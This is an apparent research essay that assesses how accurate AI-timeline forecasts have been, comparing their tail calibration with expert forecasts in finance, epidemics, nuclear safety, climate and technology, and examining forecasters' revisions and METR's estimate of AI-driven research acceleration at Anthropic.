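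A quarter of the LEAP experts gave the outcome at least a 50% chance of happening by 2030, while another quarter gave it 10% or less. Its happening in 2026 is much less surprising for the first group.

The forecasters seem to have been more wrong about when the next Millennium Prize Problem would be solved than about whether AI would solve it. In December 2024, the crowd forecast on Metaculus' *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI* was 40%.

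Who was right can also depend on the exact wording of a question. The mid-2026 crowd forecast comes from Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), which requires AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. Alpöge's work with Claude might not count under those terms, although it would under LEAP's. Only 17 people had forecast on the Metaculus question, so its 26.5% is weak evidence of what informed people believed.

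A low probability on the same subject turned out well too. On *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, a Metaculus question by clearthis and Caracoa, 73 forecasters gave a 1% chance that AI would solve one before July 2025. No AI system had solved one by then, though one did fourteen months later.

### Predictions that came too early

Company leaders' public predictions about AI usually have dates but no probabilities. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) collects the most prominent ones. By September 2026, it had settled five of the eleven predictions and counted four as failures. Three of the failures were predictions for 2025: Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code, and OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce.

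The fourth failure dates from 2016, when the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. The number of American radiologists instead grew by 17% between 2014 and 2023. That growth is good evidence against his advice, but it doesn't measure whether AI can read scans better than a radiologist, which is what he predicted.

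A site that records the most attention-grabbing claims will contain many extreme ones, so four failures out of five don't give a general failure rate. Todd thinks company leaders were only a little too optimistic. He estimates that what they expected within six months usually took between six and eighteen months. Someone who treated their dates as the early end of a range instead of the middle would have done fairly well.

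Older expert surveys did include a 10% date. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 that asked when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median answers were 2022 for a 10% chance and 2040 for a 50% chance. Such machines did not exist by the end of 2022, which is only weak evidence against a 10% forecast.

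In Todd's assessment, AI has not had large effects on GDP or employment either, and he and most other forecasters had not expected any by now. But use of AI and spending on it have grown faster than forecast. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd's median forecast for leading AI companies was $225 billion by the end of the year, which may have been too optimistic.

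Some everyday tasks have also lagged behind AI's results in mathematics. *Hurtling through 2026*, a mid-2026 check on predicted abilities, discusses organising a birthday party for about twenty guests, including the invitations, food and decorations. AI seemed able to do every part of the job, but nobody seemed to be using it for the whole job.

### AI 2027 compared with events

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that progress had been about 70–90% as fast as in its *AI 2027* scenario, compared with the 65% it had found for 2025 alone.

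If that pace holds, an event that the scenario placed two years after its April 2025 publication would take 27 to 34 months. It would happen between about June 2027 and February 2028 instead of in April 2027.

In September 2026, Anthropic was bringing in revenue of around $65 billion a year, more than the $38 billion the scenario projected for the largest AI company at that time.

The scenario followed its authors' modal year and not their later medians, so they had expected progress to be somewhat slower than the scenario depicted. Even though the forecasters were grading themselves, a pace of 70–90% is remarkably close for a story that many people had dismissed as extreme. The result supports their view of progress so far, but it can't yet test the scenario's most important claim, that AI will speed up AI research so much that superhuman coding leads to superintelligence within months.

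### How much the surprises count

Seven of these outcomes had a forecast probability of 10% or less from at least one group or model. Five happened: the scores on MATH and MMLU, the Olympiad gold medal, the solution of a Millennium problem, and the speed-up in AI progress that surprised the AI Futures Project in November 2026. The other two, a solution before July 2025 and human-level AI by 2022, did not.

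About 70% of those seven events happened despite stated chances of 10% or less, but this doesn't show that the forecasters were very poorly calibrated, because the seven are obviously not a fair sample. Reviewers write about surprises, and Todd published his review soon after AI's most famous success in mathematics up to then. A fair sample would also include the tournament's many unlikely events that never happened.

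The five surprises also overlap, so they are closer to one or two independent surprises than to five. Three are about mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically, and general improvements in language models contributed to all five. A forecaster who underestimated one cause, such as how quickly AI would learn to reason through long problems, could have been wrong about most of them.

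The choice of questions also matters, because people write forecasting questions about tests that AI companies care about and work to improve their scores on. Epoch AI notes that some people's job is to raise scores on SWE-Bench Verified. Progress on such a test will probably be faster than progress on work that nobody has turned into a test.

### Thin tails or misplaced centres?

On test scores and mathematics, nearly all the large surprises were cases of progress being faster than forecast. If the forecasters' medians had been right and their ranges only too narrow, slow progress should have surprised them about as often. The main problem was therefore that their whole distributions were too late.

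Widening the range would not have been enough in the tournament. If the superforecasters' forecasts for MATH, MMLU and QuALITY are treated as bell curves, they gave an average chance of 12% to scores at least as high as AI reached. Doubling the width of each curve would have raised this average to 27%. No amount of widening could have raised it above 50%, because all three results were above the median. Moving each curve up by one standard deviation instead would have raised the average to 42%.

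Some ranges were also too narrow, in some cases because Hypermind's software forced them to be. In the AI Digest survey, 42% of the 80% intervals for revenue missed the outcome, when only 20% should have. Steinhardt thinks most inexperienced forecasters underestimate how wide a 95% interval has to be. But on the survey's five AI tests, the medians were mostly close and about 81% of the 80% intervals contained the outcome. Both errors are therefore avoidable, at least for forecasts a year ahead.

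People whose timelines rest on the same slow view of AI progress should therefore move their whole distributions earlier, which also puts more probability in the early tail. The correction is smaller for someone who expected high test scores but doubts that they lead quickly to transformative AI. Epoch AI contrasts Lifland, whose median was around 2031 at the time, with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is decades away. One important difference between them is how closely they think test scores track the ability to do real work.

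So far, accuracy on short-term questions has not shown whose long-term forecasts are right. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast the AI tests about as well as those who expected it later. In the tournament, short-term accuracy barely correlated with beliefs about long-term risks.

One of the tournament's unresolved questions, which relates more directly to AGI's arrival, is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts gave it 9%. If he does, the evidence will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.1 to 1.

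## How have tail forecasts turned out in other fields?

The surprises in AI so far may amount to only one or two independent events, which is too few to show how often a 10% forecast comes true. Other fields have records with thousands of outcomes. In most of them, forecasters' ranges are too narrow, often by a lot, but a few groups do much better.

### How often the truth falls outside the range

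*A progress report on the training of probability assessors* (Alpert and Raiffa, 2013), a chapter first printed in 1982, describes early experiments in which Harvard students gave ranges for quantities such as the number of eggs produced in the United States in a year. The students tried to make their ranges wide enough to miss the truth only 2% of the time. In typical experiments of this kind, the ranges miss 20–45% of the time. Alpert and Raiffa found that feedback on a first set of answers roughly halved the misses, but the ranges still missed about ten times as often as they should have.

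Results from students guessing about eggs may not apply to experts. The mathematician Roger Cooke has spent decades collecting better evidence. In his method, experts forecast quantities from their own field, including some whose true values the analysts already know or will soon learn. The experts usually give a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile for each quantity. The analysts then give more weight to the experts who did best on the questions with known answers.

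Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, explain how to judge an expert from ten questions. If the expert's 90% ranges are right, about one of the ten true values should fall outside them. Three or more will fall outside by chance about 7% of the time, four or more 1%, and five or more 0.2%. Rongen, Nane and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment*, applied a test of this kind to 530 experts from 49 studies. An accurate expert would fail roughly 5% of the time, but 73% of these experts failed.

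*Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data* (Nane and Cooke, 2024) gives complete results for one panel, in which 20 experts each forecast 16 quantities for a study of ice sheets. Across these 320 forecasts, the true value was below the expert's 5th percentile 67 times and above the 95th at least 61 times, so each tail held about 20% of the outcomes instead of 5%.

The size of the error varies, though. *A study of expert overconfidence* (Lin and Bier, 2008) examined about 5,000 of these 90% ranges and found significant differences in overconfidence among studies, experts and questions. A correction that works for forecasts about ice sheets could therefore be quite wrong for forecasts about AI.

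### One-in-ten forecasts in calm and volatile years

The closest parallel to a 10th percentile comes from finance. Every quarter, researchers at Duke University asked the finance chiefs of American companies to fill in the blank in "There is a 1-in-10 chance the actual return will be less than ___%", referring to the S&P 500 share index over the next year. They asked for the 90th percentile in the same way. Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, in *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), compared more than 13,300 of these forecasts with the results:

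| Surveys | Return below the 10th percentile | Inside the 80% range | Above the 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, 2001–2011 | 30.5% | 36.3% | 33.2% |
| June 2003 to November 2006, a calm period | 5.3% | 59.1% | 35.5% |
| Quarters with above-median expected volatility | 40.8% | 23.0% | 36.2% |

Over the whole decade, bad returns came three times as often as forecast, but in the calm period they came only about half as often. Someone who checked only the calm period would have thought the lower tail was too fat. A few quiet years could mislead a reviewer of AI forecasts in the same way.

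The finance chiefs' ranges averaged 14.5 percentage points, while the middle 80% of actual one-year returns from 1950 to 2011 spanned 42.2 points. Only 3.4% of the chiefs gave a range that wide, although most of that history was public when they answered.

*The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020) extended the record to 2017. The share of outcomes inside the 80% ranges fell to 31.5%, and was 24% for surveys after mid-2011. The central forecasts were right on average, at about 5% a year, so the distributions would have been fixed by widening them rather than moving them up or down.

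Epidemic forecasts show the same problem, with errors in both directions. The 2014 Ebola outbreak was less severe than experts had predicted. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* found that fewer than half of the outcomes fell inside experts' 75% ranges, mostly because the pandemic was worse than they expected. Forecasters who had lowered their COVID-19 forecasts to correct for the Ebola error would have done even worse.

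Soll, Palley and colleagues offer an explanation in *Overconfidence in probability distributions*. In their experiments, people's distributions were about as spread out as the real quantities, which would have been right if people had known where those quantities were centred. They knew they didn't, but they failed to widen their distributions to allow for it. AI forecasters who ignore the possibility that their model is wrong make a similar mistake.

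### Experts who are wrong together

In the ice-sheet panel, the misses were concentrated on certain questions. On one question, 15 of the 20 experts set their 5th percentile above the true value, and on another, at least 14 set their 95th percentile below it. Differences between questions explained 55% of the variation in the panel's results, and differences between experts explained less than 2%.

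An AI milestone has only one arrival date, so if its early arrival would surprise one forecaster, it would probably surprise most of the others too. In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) studied 40 panels and found that agreement among experts did not predict how well a panel performed. Experts whose ranges contained or missed the true value on the same questions as most others' did tended to be accurate in panels that were accurate overall, and inaccurate in panels that were not. Agreement is therefore reassuring only if the panel is already known to be good.

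In 1986 Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff compared old measurements of physical constants with later, more accurate values, and found that physicists had made their error bars too small. For example, the recommended speed of light in 1941 was 299,776 kilometres per second, give or take 4. The true value is 299,792, which differs by four times the stated margin. Several earlier measurements had agreed closely, but measurements can agree and still share an error that shifts them all in the same direction.

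Combining forecasts badly can make them worse. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives the example of two experts whose 90% ranges are 0 to 1 and 10 to 11. Averaging their percentiles gives a range of 5 to 6, which is just as narrow as the originals, though both experts consider it very unlikely. Averaging their probabilities instead spreads the combined forecast over both original ranges.

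*Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* reports that averaged percentiles failed a test of accuracy in 28 of 49 studies, while combinations weighted by past performance failed in 3. Equal-weight averages of probabilities also did well. Cooke and colleagues gave them a mean accuracy score of 0.54 on questions held back for testing, where a perfectly accurate forecaster would expect 0.5. Each test used only a few questions, so it could detect only large errors. Still, the result suggests that averaging the probabilities of overconfident experts can produce tails of about the right size. A summary that averages respondents' 10% dates loses this benefit because it averages percentiles instead.

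Rongen and colleagues also tested whether a curve can supply a missing percentile. For experts who had given five percentiles, they hid the 25th and 75th and tried to recover them from the other three using two kinds of curve. Neither kind recovered them well, even though the hidden values were between known ones. Estimating a 10% date for transformative AI from a panel's 25%, 50% and 75% dates is harder, because the missing date is earlier than the known ones.

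### When feedback helps

The finance chiefs found out every year whether they had been right, but their ranges hardly improved. Boutros and colleagues tracked individuals and found that after a miss they widened their next range by about 2 percentage points on average, when they needed to add more than 25. They added 3 points after the first miss and, by the ninth, nothing. The most overconfident quarter widened their ranges the least, by 3.2% after a miss, compared with 23.7% for the least overconfident quarter.

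A Bayesian explanation fits this pattern. Someone who is very sure that the market is calm treats a crash as a freak event and barely revises that belief, while a person with a vaguer belief learns from the crash. AI forecasters who are sure of their model might respond to a surprising year as the finance chiefs did.

Weather forecasters have a far better record. In two American studies from the 1970s, their 75% ranges for temperature contained 73% and 79% of the outcomes. They forecast the same quantity every day, learn the answer the next day, and have good physical models. In a three-year tournament on geopolitical questions, thousands of forecasters were overconfident by only about 3%. They answered many questions, and the organisers had designed the questions and training to improve accuracy. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) reports that even two minutes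 of training significantly improved judgements in a study of 1,894 national security officials.

| Forecasters | Stated share inside the range | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Finance chiefs, to 2017 | 80% | 31.5% |
| Experts on COVID-19 | 75% | Under 50% |
| Ice-sheet panel | 90% | At most 60% |
| Weather forecasters | 75% | 73% and 79% |
| AI Digest's survey for 2025 | 80% | 77.5% |

The AI forecasters did very well by this standard, but they were forecasting only one year ahead. Someone forecasting an arrival date has no series of outcomes to learn from.

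### Reactors, earthquakes and banks

Engineers and bankers often calculate tail probabilities with models instead of asking people for them. In 1975, a team led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen estimated that an American nuclear reactor had about a 1 in 20,000 chance of a core meltdown each year. The team worked through sequences of failures, such as a broken pipe followed by a failed pump, and multiplied the probabilities of the steps in each. Three years later, a review led by the physicist Harold Lewis could not tell whether the result was too high or too low, but concluded that Rasmussen's team had greatly understated its margins of error.

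In 1979 a reactor core at Three Mile Island partly melted. American commercial reactors had by then run for a total of 400 to 500 reactor-years, so the 1975 estimate implied only about a 2% chance of a meltdown. A rate of 1 in 500 per reactor-year would have implied about a 60% chance. The accident was therefore more than 25 times as likely under the higher rate, though a single event is weak evidence about the exact rate. In 1982, analysts at Oak Ridge National Laboratory used records of near misses to estimate a rate between about 1 in 600 and 1 in 220 for the 1970s. The nuclear industry thought this was far too high.

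By the end of 2011, the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years, and three accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, had badly damaged reactor cores. That is about one accident per 4,800 reactor-years, roughly four times the rate estimated in 1975. The comparison is rough, because the estimate was for American reactors and Chernobyl had a very different design. At Fukushima, a single tsunami disabled the cooling of three reactors. Multiplying the small probabilities of separate failures can greatly understate the risk when one event can cause them all.

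The 1975 report was still useful because it identified small leaks and human error as bigger dangers than the huge pipe breaks that regulators had concentrated on. A small leak and human error both contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island. A model's probability for an event can be far too low even when the model correctly describes how the event might happen.

Earthquake maps have a bad reputation that a systematic check only partly supports. A typical map shows the strength of shaking that each place has a 10% chance of exceeding in 50 years. Before the 2011 Tohoku earthquake, official Japanese assessments gave a maximum of about magnitude 8 for that part of the coast. The earthquake was magnitude 9, which releases about 30 times as much energy as magnitude 8. Critics pointed out that the deadly earthquakes in Sichuan in 2008 and Haiti in 2010 had also struck areas that maps showed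 as relatively safe.

These examples are all disasters, but a fair test also includes places where little happened. In 2020, Leah Salditch, Seth Stein and colleagues compared California's earthquake hazard maps with 162 years of recorded shaking and found that the maps generally predicted more shaking than had occurred. This suggests that the tail is too fat, the opposite of what the disasters suggest. The cause of the mismatch is uncertain, and errors in the historical records may explain part of it.

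Banks have made the tails of their loss forecasts first too fat and then too thin. Their usual risk limit, value at risk, is a loss that they expect to exceed on only 1% of trading days, or two or three days a year. A study of the six largest Canadian banks in the years up to 2005 found two such days when there should have been 74, so the tail was much too fat. In 2007, the Swiss bank UBS exceeded its limit on 29 days. Banks generally estimate these limits from recent prices, so even a limit that was too cautious during a few calm years can be much too low when conditions change. For AI, the equivalent change would be AI research starting to speed itself up.

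### Climate sensitivity

Climate scientists have narrowed an important tail in their estimates of climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, without any outcomes to check. In 1979, an American panel estimated it at 1.5 to 4.5°C. In 2013, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, still gave the same likely range, with up to a 10% chance of more than 6°C. Weitzman's argument about catastrophic risk relied on the possibility of very high values.

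In 2020, Steven Sherwood and colleagues combined three kinds of evidence: the physics of clouds and other feedbacks, the warming since the 19th century, and the climates of the distant past. Their 90% range for climate sensitivity was 2.3 to 4.7°C. When they tested less favourable assumptions, the upper end rose as high as 5.7°C. Evidence from past climates was especially useful for the upper tail, because if the climate were very sensitive, the last ice age should have been colder than it was.

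An invented example shows how separate evidence can shrink a tail. Suppose a scientist starts with a 20% chance that sensitivity is above some high value, which is odds of 1 to 4. Three independent lines of evidence each favour a lower value by 2 to 1. The odds become

1/4 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/32

or about a 3% chance. If all three lines depend on the same mistaken assumption, they count as only one, and the chance is 11%. Sherwood and colleagues spent much of their effort on whether their lines of evidence were really independent.

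AI forecasters also combine several approaches, such as extrapolating time horizons, coding uplift and revenue, but these have more in common with each other than the approaches in climate science do. Climate scientists can also use conservation of energy and a record of how the planet responded to past changes, and AI forecasters have no equivalent of either.

The narrower climate range might still be wrong. Nobody has observed the final warming from doubled carbon dioxide, so scientists trust the new tail because of the evidence behind it, not because of a record of correct forecasts.

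### Technologies that came late and early

In 1967, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. In 2002, Richard Albright reviewed the list with the help of other judges and concluded that fewer than half had arrived in time, but about 80% of the forecasts for computing and communications were correct. In other fields, most of the wrong forecasts were too early.

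A list like this can't easily reveal the opposite error. An innovation predicted to arrive by 2000 counts as a success whether it came in 1999 or 1970, and an innovation that nobody predicted isn't on the list. So these reviews find many false alarms and few surprises, even if both are common.

In 1955, the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to control fusion energy within two decades, but seventy years later no fusion plant supplied electricity to a grid. By contrast, colleagues recalled Enrico Fermi saying in 1939 that there was perhaps a 10% chance of a fission chain reaction in uranium, and his own team produced one in December 1942.

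Solar power provides a more systematic example of surprisingly fast progress. Rupert Way and colleagues at Oxford collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar panels would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projection was 2.6% a year, and none was above 6%. The actual fall was 15% a year. At that rate, the cost halves in a little over four years, compared with 26 years at 2.6%. A forecaster who had used even the fastest of these projections to set the earliest plausible date for cheap solar power would have set it much too late.

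Manufacturers make solar panels in huge numbers and can improve each generation quickly, while fusion researchers have to build enormous machines that take decades. This may explain much of the difference, and AI shares features with both. Companies can test and improve software within days, which favours fast progress, but data centres and power stations take years to build.

### Wider or later?

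The evidence so far suggests widening the early tail, but ordinary projects often finish later than forecast, which suggests thinning it. In 1994, the psychologists Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross reported that students expected to finish their theses in 34 days on average and took 56. Even their worst-case estimates averaged only 49 days. In a later study, students gave dates by which they were 50%, 75% and 99% sure they would finish an academic project, but only 13%, 19% and 45%, respectively, finished by those dates. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, found that only 8.5% of more than 16,000 projects met both their budget and their schedule.

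We can compare these two corrections on the earlier lognormal curve, which has a median of 10 years and a 10th percentile of 2.5 years. One doubles the spread on a logarithmic scale. This is a milder correction than the finance chiefs needed, since their stated standard deviations were less than a third of the real one. The other multiplies all dates by 1.64, which matches the students' average delay.

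| Correction | Median | Chance within 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 years | 10% |
| Later only | 16.4 years | 4% |
| Wider only | 10 years | 26% |
| Both | 16.4 years | 19% |

Together, the two corrections make the early tail fatter even though they move the median more than six years later. To bring the chance back to 10% with the wider spread, the median would have to move to 40 years. So forecasts can be too early on average and still have early tails that are too thin.

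Even so, some AI timelines may not need a fatter early tail. Lifland's August 2026 forecast for AC had a 10th percentile about 10 months away and a median about 41 months away. Doubling the spread between those two points on a log scale would have moved the 10th percentile to about two and a half months away, which is too soon for a company to plan, train and test a new AI system. His 80% range already covered more than four decades and included an allowance for error, so widening it again could count the same uncertainty twice.

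The evidence about delays also has limits. The students were predicting their own work, and Buehler and colleagues found that outside observers tended to predict that the work would finish later than it did. AI company leaders are more like the students than independent forecasters are. Also, most projects have one team, whereas the arrival date of transformative AI depends on the fastest of several companies. If each of five companies had an independent 4% chance of succeeding within 2.5 years, the chance of at least one success would be 18%. If they all faced the same obstacles, it would stay close to 4%.

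### What the reliable forecasts had

Weather forecasters get daily feedback on thousands of similar cases. AI forecasters have something comparable for test scores, revenue and perhaps time horizons, where new results arrive every few months. They can practise on these and use Cooke's method to find out whose ranges are too narrow. Cooke and colleagues found that weighting experts by performance beat equal weighting in 42 of 49 studies, judged by a combination of accuracy and precision on held-back questions. But those questions were similar to the ones used to set the weights, and next year's test scores are very different from the arrival date of transformative AI.

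Physical limits help AI forecasters less than they help climate scientists. Training time can rule out some arrivals in the next few months, but in three years developers could build new data centres and train several generations of AI. Such limits therefore leave most of the disagreement about a 10% chance of arrival unresolved. They are weaker still if the necessary hardware already exists and only a better algorithm is needed.

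## How stable are the low percentiles from one revision to the next?

During 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research moved his 25th percentile for the full automation of AI research from July 2028 to July 2030. His median also moved by two years, from January 2032 to January 2034. The earlier numbers are approximate because he partly reconstructed them later.

Only a small part of this change can come from nothing having arrived in 2025. Suppose his January forecast gave that year a 3% chance. By the conditioning rule, the new 25th percentile is the date at which the old curve reaches 27.25%. If the probability between his two published points is spread evenly, that date is about four months after July 2028. The other twenty months of the change came from him revising his views.

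### Revisions since April 2025

Eli Lifland's 10th percentile for AC seems much more stable:

| Date of forecast | 10th percentile | Median | Wait until 10th percentile | Wait until median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Mid-2027 | 2032 | 18 months | About 75 months |
| August 2026 | June 2027 | January 2030 | 10 months | 41 months |

The date of the 10th percentile hardly changed, but both waits, measured from the date of each forecast, shrank by about 45%. Lifland had shortened the whole distribution roughly in proportion, and at the early end the eight months between forecasts offset the shorter wait. When a low percentile is already close to the present, its date can stay the same through a large revision.

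For most revisions, forecasters explain only the median. AI Futures Project collected these medians for AGI, meaning TED-AI:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July or August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Several of these changes had little to do with new AI systems. Lifland's July revision followed corrections to the *AI 2027* model and evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down. Kokotajlo's August revision followed a conversation with Greenblatt. According to AI Futures Project, the new December 2025 model put full coding automation three to five years later than the old one, largely because the modelers now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. Eleven months later, they concluded that this speed-up was much larger than the new model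 had predicted.

The direction reversed in early 2026, when Kokotajlo's median for AC moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. AI Futures Project gives two main reasons for Kokotajlo's change. He cut his estimate of how long AI's time horizon takes to double from 5.5 months to 4, after METR improved its test and measured new models. He also cut the horizon he thought AC would need from three working years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

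A plain exponential curve starting at 1.5 hours gives a rough estimate of how much each reason matters. With the old settings, AC was 66 months away on this curve. The faster doubling time reduces this to 48 months, and the lower requirement reduces it further to 42. On this estimate, about three quarters of the change came from a measured trend, and the rest from one forecaster's impression of one AI system. The actual model's curve bends upwards, so the real effects were smaller.

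Other forecasters moved in the same directions. In 2023 and 2024, most of those who published repeated AGI forecasts moved them earlier. In 2025, several moved them later, including Peter Wildeford, Dario Amodei and the Metaculus crowd. In one comparison, everyone who revised their forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. The shared direction is unsurprising because they were all responding to the same news.

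Long runs in one direction are more suspicious, because they can mean that a forecaster is updating too slowly on old evidence. Since April 2025, Kokotajlo's medians have moved later three times in a row and then earlier three times. If each direction were equally likely every time, six revisions would contain at most one reversal about 19% of the time, so this pattern is only weak evidence that he updates too slowly.

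### When is a change of mind a fault?

Forecasters should change their forecasts when they learn something, but they shouldn't expect a forecast to rise or fall on average. Someone who gives an event 10% today and expects to give it 20% next month should say 20% now. Today's probability has to equal the average of the probabilities the forecaster might give later, weighted by how likely each one is.

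In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2021) turned this into a test that works even if nobody knows what evidence the forecaster saw. They measure movement by squaring each change in the probability p and adding the squares. They measure uncertainty by p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

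The proof takes one line of algebra. If the probability goes from p to q, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

The average value of q is p, so the right-hand side averages zero.

Suppose a forecaster gives AC a 10% chance of arriving by some date and is waiting for a report. There is a one in five chance that the report will raise the probability to 50%, and otherwise it will lower it to zero. The expected movement is

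0.2 × 0.4² + 0.8 × 0.1² = 0.04

The uncertainty starts at 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. It ends at 0.25 one time in five and at zero otherwise, which averages 0.05, so the expected fall is also 0.04.

If the report raises the probability to 50%, that single jump adds 0.16 of movement, nearly twice the 0.09 that a rational forecaster should expect over the whole life of the question. It also increases uncertainty. The forecaster has still done nothing wrong, and would make this jump one time in five. A rational forecaster's 10% forecasts should not reach 50% more often than that. Forecasts that reach 50% should come true half the time, so if more than 20% of the 10% forecasts reached 50%, more than 10% of them would come true.

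A single path is therefore weak evidence about whether a forecaster updates rationally. For a forecast that starts at 10%, Augenblick and Rabin show that total movement must exceed 1.64 before a reviewer can reject rational updating with 95% confidence. The forecast would have to jump between 10% and 50% eleven times to exceed that. Augenblick and Rabin expect the true cutoff to be lower, but don't know by how much.

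A single path can't show that a forecaster moved too little, either. Suppose the probability falls from 10% to zero in 24 equal monthly steps as the deadline approaches without an arrival. The total movement (the sum of squared changes) is only 0.0004. This can still be rational, because most of the expected movement comes from cases in which the milestone arrives and the probability jumps to 100%.

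The test becomes useful with many questions. Augenblick and Rabin suggest a total movement of at least 3, which would take about 33 independent questions that each start at 10% and run until the answer is known. They applied the test to more than 3,000 people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events and found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. Forecasters who moved too much on one question tended to do so on others. In a large sports-betting market, the movement in prices almost exactly matched the fall in uncertainty.

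AI timelines are hard to test this way because forecasters publish dates that move. Augenblick and Rabin proved that a rational forecaster's expected value for a quantity can follow any path if the quantity's possible values are unlimited. Median arrival dates have the same problem, and they also tend to drift later when nothing happens. A reviewer needs every revision to include the probability of the same fixed event, such as TED-AI before 2028. Kokotajlo's distribution from early 2026 reached 10% for TED-AI during 2027. By November 2026, he and his colleagues gave probabilities between 35% and 65% for TED-AI before 2028. The change from 10% adds between 0.06 and 0.30 of movement, although part of it may come from their decision in August to assume development at full speed.

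How far to trust a revision also depends on the strength of the evidence behind it. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found, in an experiment and in betting and financial markets, that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. This is a reason to distrust Kokotajlo's update in response to a single impressive AI system. The November 2026 revision is harder to judge because forecasters disagree about how strong the evidence was.

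### What METR found at Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's assessment, published on 5 November 2026, of how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. Over eleven weeks, METR staff held about fifteen interviews with employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with 1.3 to 3 times plausible. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks.

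The main measurement was Anthropic's version of a capability index that combines many tests. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. METR said this may be because the earlier figures for Anthropic were too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

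METR's guess that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration matters as much as the measurement. If AI's share is s and the overall acceleration is A, a simple estimate of the part due to AI is A^s. With A = 2 and s = 0.8, this gives 1.74, close to the 1.7 that the AI Futures Project used.

| Overall acceleration | Due to AI, if its share is 80% | Due to AI, if its share is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.23 | 1.14 |
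| 1.4 | 1.31 | 1.18 |
| 2 | 1.74 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 2.41 | 1.73 |

Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. METR also said that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

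Some of the information had existed for months. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, though less than twofold. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic gave a central estimate just under two in a private version and said the true figure might be higher. The company thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

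This helps explain why outside forecasts jumped in November. Evidence that might have moved them in several small steps became public all at once. The expected movement is the same either way, but a single jump looks more dramatic.

### Fewer than 4% of the runs

The AI Futures Project published its new forecasts five days after METR's report. A 1.7-fold speed-up from AI was about five months ahead of the schedule in the *AI 2027* scenario. Even in Kokotajlo's August version of the model, fewer than 4% of runs reached that speed-up by November.

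When Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs that matched the 1.7-fold figure, the median for SAR was three months away, in February 2027. Requiring runs to match the 1.2-fold figure for May as well moved the median later, because most of the runs that matched the 1.7-fold figure grew faster between May and November than the two figures imply.

After filtering, the new forecast consisted only of runs from the extreme end of the August forecast. In those runs, several inputs happened to be unusually favourable, and the modellers had little earlier evidence about whether such combinations were realistic. If the model was wrong about which input values tend to occur together, an error that had been in the tail of the August forecast now affects the median of the new one.

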